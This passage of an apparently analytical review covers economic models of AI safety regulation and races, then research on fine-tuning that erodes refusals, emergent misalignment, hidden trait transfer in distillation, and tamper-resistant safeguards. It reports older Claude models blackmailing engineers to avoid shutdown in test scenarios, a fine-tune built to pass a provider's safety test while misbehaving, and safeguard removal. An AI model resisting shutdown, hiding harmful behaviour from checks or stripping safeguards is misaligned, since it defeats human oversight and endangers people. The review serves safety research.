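If a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, the generalist can stop investing, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 to sell anything and would still make a profit of about 0.005. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. With this split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 also lowers safety, and a minimum of 0.38 would cut it by nearly a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some such range exists for every split that gives both parties a share. They also find the effect in simulations where the parties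 invest in performance as well as safety.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the quadratic costs in this model and to its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The algebra suggests two more specific causes. Laufer's specialist adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives, so without a rule, any cut by the generalist makes the final product less safe and reduces the generalist's revenue. A minimum removes that penalty because the specialist has to make up the difference. Tsoy's firms make up the difference even without a rule, so a minimum below their target gives the provider no new opportunity to cut safety.

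The models also differ in when the parties bargain. Laufer's generalist agrees its share before it invests, so it gains nothing by saving the specialist work, whereas Tsoy's provider bargains after investing and collects part of the saving. This difference alone would be enough to change the result. If Laufer's generalist bargained over the specialist's profit after investing, a minimum below the unregulated level would have no effect. A developer that can charge more for a safer model is in roughly the position of Tsoy's provider, while one tied to a long fixed-price contract is closer to Laufer's generalist.

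Minimums for both parties avoid the problem. If the generalist has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each party earns 0.25, which is more than it earns without regulation. The parties could not get the same result by promising to meet these levels, because once the generalist had invested, the specialist would earn more by doing less than it had agreed. A company may therefore ask for regulation out of self-interest without wanting to hurt its competitors. However, the model has no competing developers and can't be used to tell which motive a real company has.

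In Laufer's model, a weak rule doesn't backfire for an open-weight developer that takes no share of builders' revenue, because that developer has no financial incentive to invest in safety and so has no safety investment to cut.

### Rules that reward openness

Some laws treat open models more leniently than closed ones, which gives developers a reason to open their models. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers would respond. A developer chooses a degree of openness between 0 and 1, and pays a penalty if its choice is below a threshold set by the regulator. The penalty represents the cost of rules from which open models are exempt. By opening its model, the developer gives up fees but gains reputation and lowers its hosting costs. Openness also makes the model cheaper for a specialist to improve.

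The effect of a rule that pushes developers to open their models depends mainly on how good the model already is. When running costs are low, a specialist can add about 0.5 to the performance of a fully open model, whatever its starting point. That would make a model that starts at 0.1 about six times as good, but improve one that starts at 5 by only a tenth. Both the developer of a weak model and the specialist may therefore gain from the rule. With a stronger model, the rule moves money from the developer to the specialist. If the rule's threshold is too demanding for the size of the penalty, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, and nobody benefits. If the threshold and penalty are both extreme, the developer withdraws the model.

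The economic model predicts that developers will keep their most capable AI models closed, which broadly fits the capability lag of open models behind closed ones. It explains the release of Kimi K3, which was open and close to the frontier, less well because it leaves out reasons for release such as selling other products or weakening a rival.

Safety risk appears in this economic model only as part of the developer's cost of release. Qiu and colleagues say that a regulator would have to consider the risks of more capable AI models separately. This is a serious gap for policy, because a penalty large enough to make a developer open a dangerous AI model would count as a success on the measure of openness, even though nobody could reverse the release.

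### Races that erode caution

Race models describe developers competing to be first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential one. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates that model's rules. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid a disaster. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every team with nothing.

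Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, know each other's capability, and gain nothing if the other wins. If both are as careful as possible, the stronger team wins. The weaker team can overtake it by cutting its safety level below 0.7, so the stronger team has to cut its own level too. This continues until the weaker team's safety level reaches zero. The stronger team can then win with a safety level of 0.3, which equals its lead in capability. If that level is its chance of avoiding disaster, the chance of disaster is 70%.

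A smaller lead therefore means less caution. If each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the best team's average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. *Racing to the Precipice* reports that more teams and more enmity between them can each increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. By this logic, open-weight models that catch up with the frontier would make the leaders less careful. But this assumes a single prize, and a company that spends another month testing a chatbot usually loses some sales to its rivals, which it can win back later.

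The 2025 paper *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents a model in which players deploy early no matter how large the disaster would be, "as if the risk were not there". The likely reason is that holding back offers little protection when a rival can cause the same disaster.

Holding back is more attractive if it leads the rival to hold back too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each advance until they choose to stop permanently. Each step by the leader risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm with no rival continues as long as the next step would raise its future profits by a larger percentage than the risk it adds. For example, it would continue if another month of development added 3% to future profits and carried a 1% risk of disaster, but would stop if the risk were 4%.

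If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. Once the risk outweighs what a firm could gain over a rival that stood still, either firm can stop and count on the other to follow. If news of a stop travels too slowly, or if each firm has too little confidence that its rival is rational enough to stop, there are outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster news isn't always better, because at moderate levels of trust it can lead each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

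*Racing to the Precipice* reaches the opposite conclusion about information, that teams become more dangerous as they learn more about each other. In that older model, teams learn about each other's capability but choose only once and can't respond to what their rivals do, so they can use the information only to judge how careful they can be without falling behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see whether a rival has stopped and react. When a developer publishes a model's weights, rivals learn about the model's capability but still can't see whether the developer is already training a successor.

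### Collective checking of open models

The economic models above mostly treat safety as something companies buy. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that open weights add a source of safety work that no company has to pay for. They expect AI to make most work cheap while people's capacity to check it remains scarce. They model total checking capacity as the developer's own plus Ω times the public's, where Ω ranges from 0 for a closed model to 1 for a fully open one.

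Outsiders add to this capacity in two ways. Researchers can test the developer's safety claims instead of trusting them. Builders find failures the developer would miss, because they use the model in many more industries, languages and legal systems than one developer could. Catalini and colleagues accept that openness may make the worst cases of misuse worse, but they expect it to reduce average harm because people would find and patch faults sooner. They call the net effect an empirical question, but think the evidence will favour openness because most users act in good faith.

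They argue partly that closed models offer little protection to begin with because people easily bypass the safeguards, and they cite the posts of a well-known jailbreaker. Those posts show that an expert can defeat a safeguard, but not how many less skilled people give up or how many a developer catches and bans.

The benefit of varied use also depends on builders sharing what they learn. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines may find a serious fault, but its logs are private and it may have no reason to publish them.

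A more basic objection is that finding a fault helps only if someone can repair the copies already in use. Suppose a fault does the same harm every day in every copy, and each copy stays in use for a year. A closed developer finds the fault after 60 days and repairs every copy at once. With an open model, outsiders find it after 20 days. The open model still does more harm unless builders promptly install the fix in at least 88% of copies. Hosts could help reach that figure by updating one copy that serves many builders.

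The same problem arises with open-source software, but it is often manageable because people who run faulty software are usually the ones at risk and have a reason to update it. A bank whose chatbot misstates loan terms has a similar reason to update its model. But a criminal who misuses a model wants the fault, harms someone else with it, and can keep the old version.

Checking an open model can still help even if old copies are not repaired, because what researchers learn from it can improve filters, defences and later models, including closed ones. Closed developers could provide some of this benefit by giving outside researchers deep access to their models, but they would decide who gets it.

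The fact that most users act in good faith supports the argument better for accidents than for misuse. Millions of honest users make it more likely that someone will notice a common fault, but they do little to limit the damage a few dishonest users can do with a capable model.

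## Experiments on whether alignment survives fine-tuning and distillation

In Tsoy's economic model, a builder's safety training adds to the developer's, but most builders fine-tune for other reasons, such as teaching a model a hospital's vocabulary or a help desk's tone. Experiments show that this ordinary training can undo part of the developer's safety work.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, were the first to measure how fine-tuning on harmless data affects a model's safety. They fine-tuned OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies for harm from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8%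 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another harmless collection, raised the share by 19 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12 for Llama-2. Refusals about malware, fraud and political campaigning were among those that weakened most.

Both models are long obsolete. Newer models often show the same effect, and the exceptions provide a good deal of evidence about its causes.

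### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the answers in the builder's examples more likely. A set of booking enquiries contains no requests that the model should refuse, so training on it does nothing to preserve refusals. The model keeps refusing only if the adjustments happen not to affect that behaviour.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations of why alignment often doesn't survive fine-tuning. Safety training seems to act mainly on the first few tokens of an answer and on a small portion of the weights, so a small change can have a large effect. It also uses far less data than the model's original training, and further training tends to return the model to its earlier behaviour, which researchers call elasticity. Not everyone accepts that safety occupies its own small region of the weights. *SafeTune*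 (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found safety and capability too entangled to separate cleanly. If so, developers may have trouble changing one without affecting the other.

Exploratory tests in *Lost in Refusal* (2026) suggest that fine-tuning doesn't weaken safeguards simply by damaging the model. An instruction fine-tune raised the rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 14.1 percentage points. Of two sets of random weight changes, each as large as the fine-tune's, one raised the rate by 0.3 points and the other lowered it by 0.3, both within the margin of error. The size of the change alone therefore can't explain the loss of safety. A second fine-tune, on news summaries, made a model clearly better at summarising but still raised the unsafe rate by 4.5 points. This suggests that a builder shouldn't take a better score on its own task as a sign that the safeguards are intact.

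### Medicine, law and finance

Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four small open-weight models on harmless data from up to five fields, with one pass through each dataset. They averaged the refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests. The table gives the change in that average in percentage points.

| Model and refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
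| Llama-3.1-8B, 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B, 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fifteen of the sixteen fine-tuned models refused less often than before. Training on maths reduced refusals only a little, while training on general instructions reduced them a lot. Training on code barely affected one model but removed most of another's refusals, so the subject of the training data is a poor predictor of how much refusals will fall. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also found a large drop after training on general instructions from a different collection, with Llama-3.1-8B refusing only 60.5% to 65.5% of harmful requests. Seth and colleagues ran each combination once. They work for Lexsi Labs, which makes the SafeTune repair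 software, so they have an interest in finding that fine-tuning weakens refusals.

Their medical case study shows how a builder could miss the problem. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations. Its score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87% to 57.5%. It began to answer questions about making illegal drugs.

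After training on 1,035 loan decisions, a credit-risk assistant's refusal rate fell by only 4 percentage points for generally harmful requests, but from 8.3% to zero for prompts that invited unlawful discrimination. All the percentages for the discrimination test are multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests that it had about 24 prompts and that the assistant went from two refusals to none. The fall to zero is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The share of answers that justified a decision by sex, religion or another protected attribute rose more, from 67% to 96%. The measured quality of the assistant's decisions also improved, so a lender that looked only at quality would have seen no reason to hold it back.

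Customer service data can do similar damage. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* used 5,000 pairs of real booking-support messages to fine-tune open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Strong refusals fell from an average of 42.6% to single digits, and the drop was largest when the messages still contained customers' personal data.

### Experiments that found less

Not every replication finds a large loss. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) reports 216 runs fine-tuning models with 1 to 2.6 billion weights on healthcare, legal and financial data. Among the models that already had safety training, compliance with harmful requests rose by only 3.3 points on average and by 10.3 points in the worst case.

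Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) work for Canada's National Research Council and are not promoting a repair tool. For *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, they fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models on five harmless datasets, mostly maths, science and reading questions, and tested each version with 1,840 unsafe requests. Safety usually fell during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. By the fifth pass, only the smallest Llama was less safe on average than before fine-tuning. The two largest models were about as safe as before, and one Qwen model was safer.

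The number of training passes may partly explain the disagreement. Seth and colleagues stopped after one pass, when the models in the Canadian experiments were often near their worst, while Paramkusham trained for three. A builder would probably choose a later version, because task scores were generally highest at the end. The type of data matters too, and school maths and science are closer to the data in the table column with the smallest losses.

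A model can appear to recover its safety without regaining its caution. Qi and colleagues found that extra training passes did not steadily increase harm, and they suspected that overtraining had made the model worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw a similar effect in models trained on multiple-choice questions, which answered harmful requests with a single letter.

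Llama Guard, the automatic judge in those experiments, marked many of the single-letter answers as unsafe. Paramkusham found that another scoring program, which searched for phrases such as "I can't", missed them when a model typed a curly apostrophe. It therefore counted refusals as compliance, which inflated one model's failure rate several-fold. Both errors make fine-tuning look more dangerous than it is, so older results that nobody checked for them are somewhat suspect. Even with sound scoring, the choice of test can reverse the conclusion. The medical version of Llama-3.1-8B in the table refused 79.5% of the requests in one standard set and 22.1% in another. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) had already found that small choices in training and testing can shift the result substantially.

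### Released medical models

Some researchers compare published medical models with the general models they were derived from, which avoids the concern that the training method was an unrealistic one chosen for the experiment. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tested models in Japanese-language conversations, where Qwen3-8B had a safety score of 5.60 and its medical derivative scored 4.50. The gap was wider at 32 billion parameters, with scores of 6.40 and 4.85, so using a larger model did not prevent the decline.

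Another medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety measure in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026). Some of the differences were small. When the test introduced contradictory information, the medical version changed a correct answer in 12 cases that a stronger model handled properly, compared with 8 for the original, a gap that chance could explain.

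In the broader comparisons, fine-tuning does not change safety in a consistent direction. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their general counterparts and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. The UltraMedical models improved consistently, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe got worse. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. The changes were large, and the same model often improved on one test and got worse on another.

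Harmless fine-tuning therefore doesn't consistently make a model less safe, but it does mean that the developer's safety results may not hold for the fine-tuned version. A hospital that fine-tunes Qwen3 can learn little about the safety of its own version from the original model's test results.

### From a fine-tuned model to a product

Most of these experiments send harmful requests to a model without the safeguards of a deployed product. A product usually adds instructions, filters and user accounts, and nearly all of its customers make ordinary requests, such as booking a room or asking about a prescription. If a clinic's chatbot no longer refuses to explain drug synthesis, it can cause harm only if someone asks and no filter catches the answer. Because harm depends on these other conditions, a 30-point fall in refusals can't be converted into a number of incidents.

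The experiments could also understate the danger. Seth and colleagues did not test long conversations or instructions hidden in documents, which a deployed assistant may have to handle. In JMedEthicBench, several medical models' scores had dropped below 4.0 by the third turn of a conversation. Another gap is that the controlled experiments mostly used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, a tiny fraction of the size of the largest open models.

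Laboratory fine-tunes also leave out the precautions a builder would take. Under Tsoy's model, a bank would check carefully for misstated loan terms, which cost it money, but would have much less reason to check whether its chatbot will help a stranger write malware. Benchmarks mostly measure refusals of requests like the malware one. Field surveys are needed to find out how many derivatives reach customers, and in what condition.

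### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals of harmful requests, and it can also make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions, a failure that researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the unmodified GPT-4o gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

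In control experiments, fine-tuning on the same tasks with secure answers did not produce emergent misalignment, so training on code is not enough to cause it. Insecure answers did not produce it either when the user had asked for them for teaching purposes, so flawed code alone is not enough. The effect seems to depend on the model learning to give people bad code without telling them. A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests also behaved differently, which separates emergent misalignment from an ordinary loss of refusals.

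Betley and colleagues also tested whether safety training itself might be responsible for the misalignment, perhaps by giving the model a clear idea of bad behaviour that it could then adopt. They repeated the experiment on a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had not yet had safety training, and it became misaligned too. This result is less clear because that version answers everything with code, and it can be hard to tell misaligned code from merely insecure code.

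Later experiments produced the same effect with wrong medical, legal or financial advice, and in models from half a billion to 32 billion weights. In most model families, the larger models were more affected. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules and found none that clearly avoided the problem while teaching the narrow task equally well. They also found that the original model's internal activity on a question partly predicts how misaligned the answer will be after fine-tuning, which could eventually let developers identify risky questions in advance.

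The danger is probably modest for a builder with decent data. The training examples in these experiments were deliberately bad, and another language model had usually written at least some of them. In one follow-up that Betley and colleagues cite, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure. A company's old code surely contains security flaws, but rarely in 75% of its files. In the same follow-up, a little more training on good examples, even from another field, greatly reduced the misalignment. The more worrying case is a builder who buys training data without inspecting it, or whose supplier has tampered with it.

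### How far alignment training reaches

Training on a narrow set of good examples might affect behaviour as widely as training on bad ones, but Anthropic's results are mixed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop older Claude models from blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down, which they sometimes did in fictional scenarios. Training on scenarios like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut the misbehaviour to about zero, even though these examples looked very different from the test.

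Alignment training appears to work better when it explains the reasons for good behaviour. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of Anthropic's research, reports that training on examples of good behaviour alone reduced blackmail from 22% to 15%, while adding ethical reasoning to the same examples reduced it to 3%. It also reports that training on advice data matched the gains from training on scenarios like the test, using about 3 million tokens instead of 85 million.

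Success on one test does not guarantee success in general. In a separate project that used AI agents to find fixes for ten alignment failures, Anthropic described its evaluations as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

When a builder fine-tunes a model for a product, its alignment training has to hold up in a setting the developer may never have considered, and after the weights have changed. The Claude experiments mostly address the new setting. In the project with AI agents, Anthropic did not test whether the gains persist after extensive training on other tasks. It would take a separate experiment to show whether a model that has learned the reasons for a rule keeps following it longer under fine-tuning.

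### What distillation passes on

When a company distils Claude by training a copy of Qwen on its answers, the copy can learn Claude's refusals only if those answers include them. A company that wants coding skill has little reason to ask questions that Claude would refuse, so the copy would be left with whatever safeguards of Qwen's survived the fine-tuning. This is a prediction from the fine-tuning results, and a direct test would have to measure the copy's refusals before and after distillation. A company that wanted Claude's refusals could avoid the loss by collecting those too.

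Distillation can also pass on traits that are not visible in the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. In their simplest experiment, they told a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only plain number sequences and trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

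A GPT-4.1 teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code passed on its misalignment in the same way. Cloud and colleagues also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. In a test closer to commercial practice, they trained students on the teacher's written reasoning about school maths problems. They discarded wrong answers and anything that looked suspicious, which removed 56% of the teacher's output, but about 8% of the students' answers were still misaligned, including some that recommended murder.

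The effect depends on a common starting point, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical weights, and a small change d to those weights creates the teacher. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is a matrix that records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference, its first step is in the direction

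JᵀJd

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is d·JᵀJd = |Jd|², which can't be negative. So on any input, the student moves towards the teacher or, in rare cases, neither towards nor away from it. It therefore picks up some of what d taught the teacher, even when the training data is just numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the overlap can be positive or negative. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, but their proof covers a single small step and doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps.

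The experiments fit the theory. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, passed on animal preferences to each other, but GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B did not do so reliably. Showing a model the number sequences in its prompt, instead of training it on them, had no effect.

This result implies that if a Chinese developer trains its own model on Claude's answers, that model probably won't inherit Claude's hidden traits, good or bad, because the two models started from different weights. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which wants action against large-scale distillation, but the finding does little to support that position. Cloud and colleagues don't rule out that extensive imitation might make two unrelated models similar enough for hidden traits to pass between them.

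Derivatives of the same open model are more exposed to this risk. A builder might use one fine-tuned Qwen to write practice questions, then train another copy of the same Qwen on them. If the first had a hidden fault, the second could pick it up even if the questions looked clean. But the effect was less consistent in Qwen and Gemma than in OpenAI's models, and some preferences did not transfer at all. Customers of a closed provider can have the same problem, since Cloud and colleagues trained their OpenAI student models through the company's fine-tuning service.

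### Fine-tuning through a closed provider

Keeping a model's weights secret does not prevent fine-tuning from weakening its alignment. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset damaged the safety of GPT-3.5 Turbo more than that of Llama-2, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo customers could control only the training data and the number of passes through it. A closed provider does, however, have a series of chances to notice the damage and respond.

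A provider that offers fine-tuning can screen the training data before training starts. In 2023, Qi and colleagues submitted 100 overtly harmful examples to OpenAI, whose screening flagged none of them, though GPT-4 classified all 100 as harmful when prompted. Better screening would have caught those examples, but it can't catch datasets such as Alpaca or a hospital's consultations, which contain nothing harmful to flag.

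The provider can also add its own safety examples to the customer's data. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised its rate of very harmful replies from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 500 safety examples added, the rate after training was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was no lower, at 22.1%.

Testing the finished model is the most promising control for accidental drift, because a provider can run the same test on every customer's model and refuse to switch on those that fail. But general tests can miss harmful changes. The credit-risk assistant lost only 4 points on ordinary harmful requests and could easily have passed. A customer who sets out to deceive the provider can hide a larger problem. Qi and colleagues built a model that gave very harmful replies to 4.2% of requests in a standard test and to 63.3% under conditions the test did not cover.

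If a fault emerges later, the provider can withdraw the fine-tuned model or retrain it. With downloaded weights, these steps fall to the builder, who may lack the expertise or incentive. But the builder can also inspect and repair the model directly. Seth and colleagues restored about half of the refusals their medical model had lost by adjusting its weights, which took 4.3 seconds and did not reduce its medical accuracy. They could do this because they had the original model for comparison and had measured the loss.

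## Experiments on safeguards built into open weights

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to, and an attacker will deliberately try to remove them. Users can switch off any filter that comes with an open-weight model, so the developer has to build the protection into the weights or act before release.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Language models gain most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. If a developer removes the text on a dangerous subject beforehand, the model has little knowledge of it for an attacker to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biological threats in *Deep Ignorance*. Most of them work at EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, or at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They trained several models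 with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied only the data.

O'Brien and colleagues' filter has two stages. A simple program looks for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and passes any document with fewer than two of them, which is about 92% of documents. A small language model then reads the rest and rejects those that seem dangerous. Filtering this way took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the main model. For the main part of pretraining, though, they skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word list caught. That removed 8.4% of the documents, many of them harmless.

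The study measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original set right, compared with 25% by chance, so the study removed questions that models could guess from the answers alone. Filtering greatly reduced scores on the remaining questions. In a harder version that didn't show the model the options together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge showed no measurable loss.

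O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the finished models on biology papers of the kind they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted relearning it through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles didn't restore the knowledge in the filtered models either, although it quickly undid the safeguards added to the other models. Filtering therefore makes developers who fine-tune for harmless reasons less likely to restore the knowledge by accident, but a hospital that trained a model on medical papers might restore more than the encyclopaedia articles did.

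A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. An AI agent that searches the web could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person with the same search tool could read them without the model's help. Casper and colleagues are less reassured, because human experts search for technical answers better than novices do, and a model that knows the subject may have the same advantage. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

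Filtering also does little to prevent abusive language or a general willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these tendencies don't depend on precise facts, so a model can acquire them from almost any large collection of text. They also tried adding false biology to the training data, but this worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores.

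The models in these experiments were much weaker than commercial ones. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them once the unfiltered version scored about 50% on the original questions, and never trained them to follow instructions.

### Why filtering seemed to fail at OpenAI

OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company applied an existing filter for hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that had similar general ability but was trained without the cut to biology data. After training both models not to refuse, they found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

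The amount removed probably explains much of the difference. Suppose a model's error on a subject is inversely proportional to the amount of text on it raised to the power 0.1. Halving the text would then raise the error by 7%, while removing 99% of it would raise the error by 58%. The real numbers are unknown, but a fact that appears in hundreds of documents will still appear in many after half of them are removed.

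OpenAI's comparison also tested only the halving. The data for o4-mini had probably gone through the same filter for hazardous text, in which case the comparison can't show whether that filter worked. The two models may have differed in other ways too, whereas O'Brien's differed only in their data. In OpenAI's main biology tests, gpt-oss could search the web, which would hide gaps in its knowledge.

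The gpt-oss result is therefore evidence against light filtering, but it provides little evidence about thorough filtering. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that success may depend on the details, but note that developers rarely publish how much data they removed. Casper and O'Brien co-wrote both papers, so this is not an independent judgement of *Deep Ignorance*.

### Making a finished model hard to change

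Training data has to be filtered before an expensive training run, so developers would prefer a method that works on a finished model. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make removing safeguards almost as hard as training a new model. Unlearning is meant to suppress particular knowledge that a model has already acquired.

One of the strongest methods is circuit breaking. A developer trains small add-ons to keep the model's internal activity unchanged on harmless text but turn it in an unrelated direction on dangerous text, which scrambles the model's processing of the subject. Circuit breaking can therefore stop a model from using a dangerous passage even when the passage is in the prompt, which filtering can't do.

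O'Brien and colleagues got their best overall results by combining the two methods. But none of their defences held when they both fine-tuned a model and gave it the relevant text.

Safeguards added after pretraining tend to look much more durable in their inventors' tests than in other teams' tests. Inventors often report that a method withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best methods lasted only several hundred training steps when other teams tested them, and many failed within dozens. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *International AI Safety Report* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. These safeguards probably fail so easily because they only suppress knowledge that is still in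 the weights.

The same caution should apply to filtering, because the figure of 10,000 steps comes from the people who built the filter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides a partial check by measuring how much retraining it took to bring filtered models of up to 1.8 billion weights back to the level of unfiltered ones. Models filtered by removing whole documents, as O'Brien did, needed only 1.5 times as much retraining data as models treated with a leading unlearning method. Removing individual tokens instead raised this to 13 times as much. Filtering was harder to undo than unlearning in both cases, but how much harder evidently depends on how the filtering is done and what counts as recovery.

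*DETER* (2026) reports a way to strengthen filtering. While pretraining a model on filtered data, the developer also trains it on some of the removed text with the learning signal reversed, so that it gets worse at predicting that text. The combination made the filtered subject harder for the model to learn later, but the experiments used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in and models with about one billion weights or fewer.

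Methods are still hard to compare because researchers choose different attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common test and applies it to 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering. A developer could use the test to check an inventor's claims about a safeguard before relying on them.

### Confining dangerous knowledge to a removable part

Filtering also withholds knowledge from legitimate users. A vaccine researcher may need the virology that a developer wants to keep from everyone else, and training a separate model for each group would be very expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose training one model with removable parts. Most of them work at AE Studio, a software company, and two work at Anthropic.

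Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive field. The layer's output is then

core(x) + m₁·virology(x) + m₂·cybersecurity(x) + …

where x is the layer's input and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Training works as follows:

1. On ordinary text, the core learns. Now and then a random module is switched on as well, so that the core gets used to working with or without it.
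2. On virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only some of the time, half the time in the main experiments.
3. After training, the developer switches off or deletes the modules that a given group of users shouldn't have.

A developer releasing the model openly would have to delete the module from the file, because turning a module back on fully restored the capability in the experiments.

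Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. With the module for a field removed, a model performed about as poorly in that field as one trained on filtered data, and it was much harder to retrain in the field than a model that had undergone unlearning. GRAM produced all five versions of the model in one training run, whereas filtering needed five runs.

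The saving is smaller for a company that wants to publish only one harmless version, since filtering would also take one run. A company that wants to keep a fuller version for vetted customers can instead train a model on filtered data, publish it, and then train a private add-on with the sensitive knowledge. Roland and colleagues also tested this approach, and it worked about as well as GRAM in most comparisons.

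GRAM's more useful advantage may be that it copes better than filtering with poor labelling. When half the training data had no labels, filtering let all the unlabelled virology through, and the resulting models predicted text in the forbidden fields as well as an unfiltered model that had done 85% of its training. GRAM's models did only as well as an unfiltered model that had done 60%, probably because a module that has specialised in virology also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text. A score of 60% is still far from ignorance, although part of it reflects general language skills.

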